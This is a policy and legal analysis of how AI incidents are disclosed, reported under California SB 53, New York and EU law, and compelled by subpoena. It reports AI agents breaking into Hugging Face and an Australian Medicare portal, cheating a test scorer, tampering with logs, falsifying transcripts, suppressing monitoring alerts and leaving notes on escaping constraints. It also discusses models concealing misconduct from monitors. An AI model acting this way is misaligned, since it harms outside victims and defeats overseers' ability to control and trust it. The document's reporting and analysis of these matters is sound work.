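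METR and Redwood supplied the independent account. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They state that OpenAI redacted no information important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

OpenAI's technical report presents the attack as a by-product of models attempting to solve the test. But in a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had found a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs. METR found that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and that some 700 of them joined the attack.

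The investigators examined much less of how OpenAI's staff had responded, because their subject was the agents' conduct and they covered a limited period. OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), while the web version from Redwood Research (2026) gives a period beginning on 26 June. Both periods exclude the team's observation in May and the week after the breach in which OpenAI did not recognise its own agents' work. The public still relies mainly on OpenAI's own account of what staff did with the alerts of 27 June and 5 July.

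### The Medicare portal: 84 days

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed older training and test runs and found that an agent had broken into an Australian government website in June. The agent had been working on a test question about public medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the portal's program files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

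In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct the dates below, except those for the cyber agency and the first call to OpenAI, which come from the Guardian's reporting as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a less reliable source. All dates are in Australian time.

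| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency |
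| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, 84 days before the notice of 10 September. That was the date in California when the agent got in. It was already 19 June in Canberra, so the gap was 83 days on Australian dates.

The gap between discovery and notice matters more, because legal deadlines for reporting usually run from discovery. OpenAI has said only that it found the activity in mid-August, but the released documents show that its security team had written up the incident by 12 August. OpenAI therefore discovered the activity no later than that date, and at least 29 days passed before it told Australia. If a limit of 15 days from discovery, such as California's, had applied, it would have expired by 27 August.

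OpenAI said it spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once the investigation was complete. Although a hasty notice can be wrong and investigators had an enormous number of runs to search, Services Australia could have closed the hole in its portal without knowing why the agent had gone there. A company can also postpone its own deadline by counting an incident as discovered only after it has validated the facts. An authority checking compliance would therefore want the first flag or note about the incident as well as the finished write-up.

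OpenAI also chose a poor way to deliver the news. It sent the notice to a mailbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. The email described a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff handled it as one. They first checked that the weakness was real, and their security chief told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The government caused part of that delay, but a direct call to the national cyber agency would probably have shortened it. Australia had not detected the breach itself either, and Albanese said the government's investigation would look into why, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

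On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying it is "better to inform, even with partial information." He told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected parties of breaches immediately and update them regularly. This reverses the order in the company's framework, where outside reports draw on a finished investigation. The promise is voluntary, although Kwon also said OpenAI would support laws making such reporting mandatory.

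### Searching old records

A company can look for old incidents only if it has kept the records. OpenAI's review covered what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and Kwon said the company was going back to November 2025. Reviews on this scale can uncover many incidents within weeks, and the company has to decide whom to tell about each one and how soon.

Campus Technology's coverage of OpenAI's breach mentions three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The earliest tests took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. The word "misconfigured"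 places the fault with the people who set up the tests. An investigator would want the incident record to show when anyone at Anthropic first noticed the mistake.

Journalists sometimes report an incident before the company discloses it. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. Reuters had already reported that a swarm of the agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year and used it to cheat in tests. OpenAI said such incidents called for more transparency. By then, the Medicare breach had been on file at OpenAI for at least 24 days, and the company did not email Services Australia for another five days.

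### When a model reports on itself

Investigators would find incidents faster if models reported them as they happened. OpenAI tried to get GPT-5 Thinking to do this in its confession experiment. In an average of 4.4% of cases, the model broke its instructions and didn't report it.

How good that result is depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it broke its instructions in half of all cases, it failed to confess to about 9% of its violations, and if it broke them in a fifth of cases, it failed to confess to 22%. Both rates of misbehaviour are hypothetical, and an investigator who relied on confessions to find incidents would need to know the real one.

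The experiment rewards confessions separately because reducing a model's reward whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct may teach the model to conceal the misconduct instead of giving it up. OpenAI observed this effect in earlier work. For that reason, Diario TI reports, the company does not change the reward when its monitors flag something in training, and keeps the flagged example in the training data. OpenAI also acknowledges that its advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals. This makes the reasoning less reliable for monitoring, and confessions also call for caution because the same kind of system writes them.

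A model produces this kind of confession only when someone asks for it. The model cannot use it to alert staff unprompted, so it is not a reporting channel in the way an employee hotline is.

A model's confession also differs from the testimony of a witness, who can describe what she saw, answer questions about it and face penalties for lying. The confession is text that the model generates from whatever record of the task it still has. Agents on long tasks summarise their earlier work to make room for more, so a confession at the end may rest on the agent's own summary, with the relevant step already missing. An agent may also know little about what other agents did. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents worked in separate environments, so one agent's honest confession could have covered only its own actions and what it had read on the message board.

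Investigators therefore need to check a confession against records that the agent did not write, such as network logs and the state of the servers it used. The agent must also be unable to tamper with those records, as the Hugging Face agents tried to do with logs. If the hypothetical engineer's test agent admitted, when asked, that it had visited the website, she would know where to look, but she would still need the logs to establish when the visit took place and whether the agent had done more than read a page.

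## What the law requires companies to report and to set up

OpenAI told the European Union's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. It is doubtful whether California law required OpenAI to tell anyone, even though the state's SB 53 had been in force for six months. SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", and an agent breaking into another company's servers does not necessarily count as one.

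### Who must report in California, and what counts

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places the duty to report on every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Operations used in later fine-tuning count toward the total.

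The act's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, which are those that meet the $500 million revenue test. A start-up below that threshold that trained a big enough model would still break the law by hiding a critical safety incident, but it would not face that penalty.

The incident must also involve a model above the 10^26 threshold. LawAI points out that it is unclear from public information whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was that large. If it was not, SB 53 could cover the breach only if the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was above the threshold.

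The definition of a critical safety incident depends partly on the definition of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. In a single incident, more than 50 people would have to die or suffer serious injury, or property damage and losses would have to exceed $1 billion. The model must also do one of these things:

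- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Property can be intangible, so stolen data may count, but a fall in share value does not. The definition excludes risks from information already public in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

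A critical safety incident is any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

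### Deadlines, secrecy and penalties

Companies must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The text of the law does not make clear whether they must also report such an incident to Cal OES within 15 days.

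The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and plan to use them in an attack tomorrow. The danger is imminent, but nobody has been hurt, so the theft is not yet a critical safety incident and neither deadline applies.

The report can be brief. On its form, Cal OES asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The company may amend its report if it learns more but does not have to. This fits the bill's design, which a California State Assembly committee analysis called "a very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. LawAI complains that nothing in SB 53 lets Cal OES demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. It also wants companies to have a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.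 Without that duty, a company that doesn't look for incidents will discover fewer of them, and the reporting deadlines run only from discovery.

Large frontier developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. The state could learn of a risk from these summaries before it causes harm. But the statute does not specify how thorough the assessments must be, so a company can have less to disclose by assessing its models less thoroughly.

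The public sees little of this because risk assessments, incident reports and covered employees' reports are all exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports and covered employees' reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information.

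Failing to report carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation. The same maximum applies if a large frontier developer makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

### Two cases

One case is the hypothetical engineer's stray test agent. In the other, an agent hacks an outside company and takes some data without injuring anyone, similar to what happened at Hugging Face.

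Neither event involves tampering with model weights. Even if the hacking agent copied its own weights onto the victim's server, the company would have to report this as a weights incident only if the copying caused death or bodily injury. SB 53's amendments to the Labor Code contain a second definition of critical safety incident, under which property damage from a weights theft is enough. That definition helps determine which employees the whistleblower provisions cover, but it doesn't widen what companies must report.

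The hack comes closer to a catastrophic harm because the statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks, but the harm was too small. The company would have to report it as a catastrophic harm if, for example, the agent had destroyed a payment firm's records and caused losses of more than $1 billion. The engineer's page visit falls far short of that. The wording leaves some room for argument because it refers to "harm" without repeating the thresholds. But a catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of harm on that scale, and LawAI reads the provision as requiring harm that large.

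One more fact could most easily change the answer on loss of control. SB 53 does not define the term, though an agent operating outside its test network seems a fair example. A single injury is enough, even a minor one. If the hacked company supplied software to a hospital and the intrusion caused a nurse to give one patient the wrong dose, the developer would probably have to report. The engineer should therefore find out what the website controls and whether her agent changed anything on it.

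Deception is the only ground for reporting that requires no injury or damage. An agent that goes through an open network port has not deceived anyone. If it disguised its traffic or deleted log entries so that the test team would not notice, the engineer would have evidence of deceptive techniques. The deception must be aimed at the developer, so using stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's servers does not count. The engineer's company would also have to show that it had not designed the test to provoke deception, which should be easy for an ordinary cybersecurity test. It would then have to decide whether the behaviour showed that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

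Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied these conditions to the Hugging Face breach in July. They thought deception was arguable, because public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evidence is now stronger, because the outside investigators found that the agents had tried to tamper with logs, and LawAI adds that some falsified their own transcripts. Arnold and Llerena also thought the exception for evaluations arguably did not apply, because the test had not been designed to elicit an attack on a real company.

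They considered the increased-risk condition the hardest to satisfy. Almost every improvement in a model's capabilities raises its potential for harm, and an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. The case for reporting is that the statute requires increased risk, not actual harm. Some 700 agents evading their isolation, coordinating an attack and falsifying records would be better evidence that a far more damaging attack could happen than an ordinary capability gain would be. A cautious developer would report such an incident, but one that preferred not to would have a respectable legal argument.

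*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) describes another possible deception incident. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. If agents did this during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply, but the developer would still have to judge how much it increased catastrophic risk.

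California filed that lawsuit on 16 November under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also reports. Neither account mentions a claim under SB 53 or explains why Attorney General Rob Bonta chose these laws.

### Plans to lower the bar

State officials have treated the gap as real. Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September that asked for recommendations on new rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that these were to cover reporting "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the order used the Hugging Face attack as its example. The resulting recommendations of 18 November include broader incident reporting and a state power to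 order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They are proposals, and SB 53's definition stands until the legislature changes it. The Department of Technology must review some of the act's definitions every year, such as that of a frontier model, but not the definition of a critical safety incident.

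LawAI would require developers to report when a model circumvents their controls or carries out an autonomous cyberattack, even if no one is harmed. This rule would cover the hack, and it would also cover the engineer's incident if her agent had got around a control instead of using a port that someone had left open. Developers could apply this test more easily than one that requires them to estimate catastrophic risk.

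The drawback is that a state office could receive more reports of harmless escapes than it can handle, if test agents behave oddly as often as OpenAI says. Arnold and Llerena answer that companies could have more time to report most events, give rapid notice only of the most severe, and combine some reports. That seems a sensible compromise, provided that Cal OES gets enough staff to read the reports.

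### The channel SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act's transparency rules. Those rules include the duties to report critical safety incidents and to follow the company's own published safety framework. The act's protected disclosures cover the same two subjects. To use the internal channel, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that such a danger or violation exists.

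The statute doesn't specify how directly an employee must be responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents to be covered, so it is unclear whether the engineer qualifies. She could argue that keeping a test network closed is a way of managing the risk of losing control of a model. Her employer could reply that she keeps machines running and that other people manage the risks. The statute also mentions only employees, so contractors, whom OpenAI's own policy covers, may have no statutory right to use the channel.

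Her concern has to qualify too. One visit to a website is weak evidence of a danger to more than 50 lives, although an open gap that more capable agents could leave through might be stronger. She may find it easier to allege a violation. If the company's published framework promises closed test networks, she needs only a good-faith belief that the company broke that promise. If she thinks her employer should have reported the event to Cal OES and didn't, she can report that as well. The required channel does not cover the many lesser concerns that OpenAI invites, such as bias in a product or non-catastrophic harm to customers.

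Someone who isn't a covered employee can still report an incident to the state. Cal OES must accept incident reports from members of the public, but it only has to review those from developers.

The company must send its monthly updates to anonymous reporters too, so an ordinary suggestion box would not be enough. For safety staff at OpenAI, the updates are a considerable improvement on OpenAI's own policy. But the statute sets no deadline for finishing the investigation, so a company could presumably send "still under review" for many months.

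The company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once each quarter. Qualifying reports therefore reach the board, which OpenAI's policy doesn't guarantee for any safety concern. The law refers to "the disclosures and responses" themselves, and it isn't clear whether a summary would be enough. This matters to an anonymous reporter because her full account might contain details that let an executive identify her.

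The act exempts a company from having to share a report with an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing, but the exemption doesn't forbid the company to share it. The exemption also depends on the employee knowing whom to accuse. If the engineer writes that somebody waived a safeguard, and that person turns out to be a vice-president who counts as an officer, he would receive her report with everyone else.

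The $1 million penalty section covers missing or noncompliant documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's framework, but not failure to provide the internal reporting channel. The channel requirement is in the Labor Code part of the act, which allows courts to award attorney's fees to a plaintiff who wins a lawsuit over a violation. Enforcement may therefore depend on a covered employee willing to sue. Employers must tell covered employees about their rights, through a permanent workplace notice or in writing once a year.

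From January 2027 the attorney general must also publish anonymised, combined information about the reports it receives from covered employees under SB 53. These figures won't include reports made only inside the companies, but a rise might suggest that staff don't trust the internal channels.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, according to Arnold and Llerena. The two cases would therefore have the same outcome in all three states. The New York law isn't in force yet. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) gives 1 January 2027 as its starting date. Arnold and Llerena counted Illinois's act among existing laws in July, but it may have been enacted without having taken effect.

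New York's deadline for reporting an incident is shorter than California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred, and that the act would create an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. A company operating in both states would have to meet New York's deadline. But the word "determining" may give it more freedom than California's "discovering", because a company can investigate for weeks before determining that an incident has occurred.

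The EU's rules use a different definition. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The voluntary Code of Practice, which companies sign to demonstrate compliance, adds specific deadlines.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in November 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Reporting duty in force since August 2025; Commission fines possible since August 2026 under the AI Act's original timetable |
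| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, same definition | Serious incident; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; under the Code, 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | Cal OES, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | State oversight office | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
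| Internal channel | Required of large frontier developers for covered employees | Apparently none required by the act | Required of employers with 50 or more workers by the Whistleblowing Directive |

Europe's general whistleblower law requires companies to set up a reporting channel that is open to workers in any job, which makes it broader than California's. Companies must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The European requirement is narrower than California's in that it covers breaches of EU law, so a danger that breaks no rule may not qualify.

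Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI finds that only harm to property could plausibly apply to the hacking case, and that "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The agent stole data and broke nothing, so the statute alone would probably not require a report. California's definition counts intangible property but requires more than $1 billion in losses, so the hack does not meet that definition either.

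The European Commission's guidelines avoid the problem by treating serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. The Code does much the same. LawAI argues that a breach "related to" a model includes one that the model commits, though this isn't obvious from the wording. It argues this partly because the guidelines include a model copying out its own parameters among these breaches, and partly because the Code requires a report if a model's involvement led to a serious breach. LawAI's reading is the better one, but the guidelines and the Code don't bind the courts. The engineer's incident would need something more, such as access to private data, to count as a serious breach.

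The Act must also cover the AI model involved, and it mostly covers models that a company has put on the EU market. It exempts research, testing and development, but not real-world testing. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that lawmakers and legal experts are unsure how the exemption applies when a model under test escapes into the real world. OpenAI's internal model was not intended for release, but the company had released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, two days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. LawAI considers Sol the more natural trigger for a report. If Sol's involvement did trigger one, the company would also have to report the internal model's part.

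LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain the gaps in OpenAI's reporting. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but did not report one in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry for Ruby software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported the Australian Medicare breach, which its security team had documented by 12 August. If the Code's five-day limit applied to that breach and ran from that date, the report was due by 17 August, more than three weeks before Services Australia got its email.

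The European Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This gives companies in Europe one less reason to avoid reporting.

### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

The federal government has no equivalent statute. In October, however, its Super Intelligence Force told developers, in language that sounded like a legal order, to notify victims and repair the damage. President Trump had put this White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as AFP reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

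Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Claude also sent Philadelphia police a false report of a killing, according to *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* from the Polish broadcaster RMF24. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and reported them to the authorities.

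The Force responded that notifying those affected and repairing the harm was mandatory and a critical national-security duty. It warned that it would not tolerate late notices or inadequate repairs, but specified no penalties. Neither report mentions a statute as the basis for the demand.

On 17 October Clayton described the visa applications as a reason the Force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that the law does not already require it. The Force's job is to coordinate policy and recommend measures. It has 120 days to review existing laws, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, so its recommendations should come at about 1 February 2027. At its first meeting it set up a committee on reporting and response, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The White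 House accord that Clayton says he is building on is voluntary.

Random Lengths News, in an article on Newsom's order, states outright that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. Newsom has political reasons to stress federal inaction, but nothing Clayton has said contradicts the claim. In June a House Republican introduced a bill that would require developers to report serious safety failures and cybersecurity breaches to the federal government, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026).

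On this evidence, the October demand is a request. Other laws, such as state rules on notifying people whose personal data has leaked, may oblige a company to act in a particular case. Clayton has argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws already cover AI harms. Investigators could argue that a company violated those laws if it learned of a breach and left a victim exposed.

A developer would also have practical reasons to comply. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department excluded Anthropic from part of its supply chain after a dispute over how the military could use Claude. An appeals court upheld the exclusion, and LawAI reports that Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. The dispute was not about incident reporting, but it showed how much a developer can lose when the government refuses to buy from it.

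If the Force's work produces a federal reporting standard, it could replace part of California's. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to SB 53's or stricter, and a developer may then choose to follow it instead. The October statement, as reported, would be a poor candidate for designation because it demands immediate notice without defining which incidents it covers.

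## How authorities and litigants compel internal records

On 3 August 2026, fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep its records of the Hugging Face intrusion. Alabama and California then subpoenaed the company, and the FTC issued it a civil investigative demand. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state says that before it sued, it had obtained only public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling.

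An official or litigant could use several legal instruments to obtain the hypothetical engineer's write-up and logs. The table gives the usual rules, which are American except in the European Union row.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Is a judge needed? | Cost of refusing | Does the public see the records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation letter | Anyone who may investigate or sue | No | None at once; sanctions if evidence is lost and a lawsuit follows | No, the company keeps them |
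| Court preservation order | A judge | Yes | Contempt of court and other sanctions | No, the company keeps them |
| State subpoena | An attorney general, under a state statute | Only to enforce it | Contempt, if the company disobeys a court's order to comply | Usually not, unless the state uses them in court |
| FTC civil investigative demand | The FTC | Only to enforce it | Contempt, if the company disobeys a court's order to comply | Usually not, unless the FTC uses them in a case |
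| EU request for information | The European Commission | No | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Usually not |
| Congressional subpoena | A committee of Congress | No | Prosecution for contempt, or a civil suit | The committee decides |
| Discovery | The other side in a lawsuit | Only if the parties disagree | Sanctions, up to losing the case | Only if someone files them openly or uses them at trial |
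| Trial subpoena | The court, usually at a party's request | The judge presides over the trial | Contempt | Normally yes |

Officials can send most of these demands without a judge's approval. But a company that resists a state subpoena or an FTC demand usually risks no penalty until a judge orders it to comply, so it has time to negotiate.

### The letter of 3 August

The letter from the fifteen states listed eleven categories of material. According to the Iowa Attorney General's Office, one category covered any notes that an OpenAI agent had apparently left for future versions of itself, along with records of how OpenAI responded. The attorneys general based this on a Reuters report of such notes, found in OpenAI's infrastructure, on how agents could escape the company's internal constraints. An agent doesn't normally remember its previous task, so a note in shared storage can pass on what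 an earlier agent learned.

These notes belong to the incident record, but they are easy to lose because a company might keep its employees' emails for years and still wipe its test machines every night. A letter that covered only correspondence and reports might have missed the notes.

The letter also covered any earlier incident in which an OpenAI agent had entered a computer system without authorisation. By 3 August, that included the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. If OpenAI had not yet found the incident when the letter arrived, it could comply only by keeping old test runs without knowing which ones mattered. That is a burdensome request for a company with billions of runs, but it is probably unavoidable if investigators are to learn about incidents that nobody noticed at the time.

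The attorneys general's letter did not ask OpenAI to hand anything over. A company that objects to such a letter can negotiate over its scope or decline to follow it without a court's permission. The risk is that American courts require a party that reasonably expects a lawsuit to keep the relevant evidence, even if it has received no letter. After 3 August, OpenAI could hardly claim that it had not expected a lawsuit.

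The sanctions for losing evidence depend partly on why the company lost it. Under the federal rules for electronic records, a judge may order measures to repair the harm to the other side if the company failed to take reasonable steps to keep the records and they can't be replaced. The most severe measures, such as telling jurors to assume that the missing records were unfavourable, require a finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. The engineer's employer would therefore probably face lighter sanctions if an automatic program overwrote her logs than if a manager deleted her report. State courts have their own rules, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.

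### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

A judge can directly order a company to preserve records. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence that the service reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally erased conversations within about 30 days after a user deleted them, so potential evidence was disappearing during the litigation.

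On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the dispute, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected that this overrode its privacy promises to people with no connection to the case. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers, or customers who had an agreement with OpenAI that it would retain no data.

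In October 2025 Wang approved the parties' agreement to end the order's general requirement that OpenAI keep new logs. The change applied as of 26 September, about four and a half months after that requirement began. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and keep preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

During this time the publishers had no automatic access to the saved conversations. In a separate dispute over access, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

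None of this concerned safety reports, but a judge could use the same power on an agent's logs or the messages in a staff reporting line if they were relevant to a lawsuit. A company that had promised to delete an anonymous report after closing its own inquiry would then have to keep the report despite its promise. It could ask the judge to narrow the order, as OpenAI did, but would have to obey in the meantime unless a court suspended the order.

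### What a state can demand by subpoena

State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. On 12 June 2026, the New York attorney general's office subpoenaed the company on behalf of 42 states, according to TRT World's *OpenAI subpoenaed by 42 US states over business practices and user safety*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The investigation concerned OpenAI's business practices and its products' effects on users. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). An internal warning that ChatGPT was harming teenagers could fall within such an investigation even if it had nothing to do with escaped agents.

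Alabama's subpoena of 20 August was about the agents and grew out of the letter of 3 August. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* found that six of the subpoena's sixteen requests repeated the letter's wording almost exactly. The subpoena's deadline was 10 a.m. on 14 September.

The requests reached well beyond the July breach. The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) sets no starting date for its demand for the names of people who had raised concerns about model testing. A separate request covers concerns that safety policies or oversight were missing. The subpoena defines "OpenAI" to include its nonprofit foundation, its board members and all its employees, so a concern that a researcher sent directly to a director would count.

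Alabama also required OpenAI to identify who had destroyed any relevant document, and when, how and why. For any document withheld as privileged, OpenAI had to list the author, recipients, date and subject. A state can use these instructions to learn that a report existed even when it cannot read it. OpenAI also had to produce drafts as well as final versions. Under that requirement, a company that had softened an incident write-up between drafts would have to produce both versions. Someone responsible for the response had to swear that nothing had been concealed or altered.

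OpenAI could object that Alabama asked for too much. The Next Web points out that no request mentions Alabama's consumers or OpenAI's conduct there, although the state was investigating under its own consumer-protection law. It considers this the obvious ground for a challenge. Courts generally ask whether an investigation falls within the agency's authority, whether the information is reasonably relevant, and whether the demand is too vague or burdensome. Alabama's request for the July records seems likely to pass that test. Its request for the name of everyone who ever complained about any model test is harder to justify, although the state could reply that old complaints may show how long OpenAI had known of a weakness.

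A company can contest a subpoena by asking a court to cancel or narrow it, or by withholding some records and waiting for the state to act. Many companies instead negotiate a shorter list of records and deliver them in batches. Alabama's document contains no stated penalty for refusal.

### California's investigation

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach in September. That month he also said his office was examining OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. When he announced the subpoena at the end of the month, he described it as containing "additional questions", which suggests that OpenAI had already received some. The state's later complaint refers to "subpoenas" in the plural.

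California officials generally may not disclose private records they obtain by subpoena, but they can use them in court. The engineer's write-up could therefore stay confidential in a state file for months and then appear as an exhibit.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI seven weeks after the subpoena. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts, redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and only high-level descriptions of selected incidents. Bonta's office also told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered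 the public*, 2026).

If that description is complete, California's subpoenas had yielded no internal records, such as alerts, logs, concern reports or employees' messages to one another about the agents.

OpenAI disputes the accusation. According to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, company spokesman Drew Pusateri said OpenAI had not stonewalled and had briefed the attorney general's office several times. He also said the company had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with Bonta's office.

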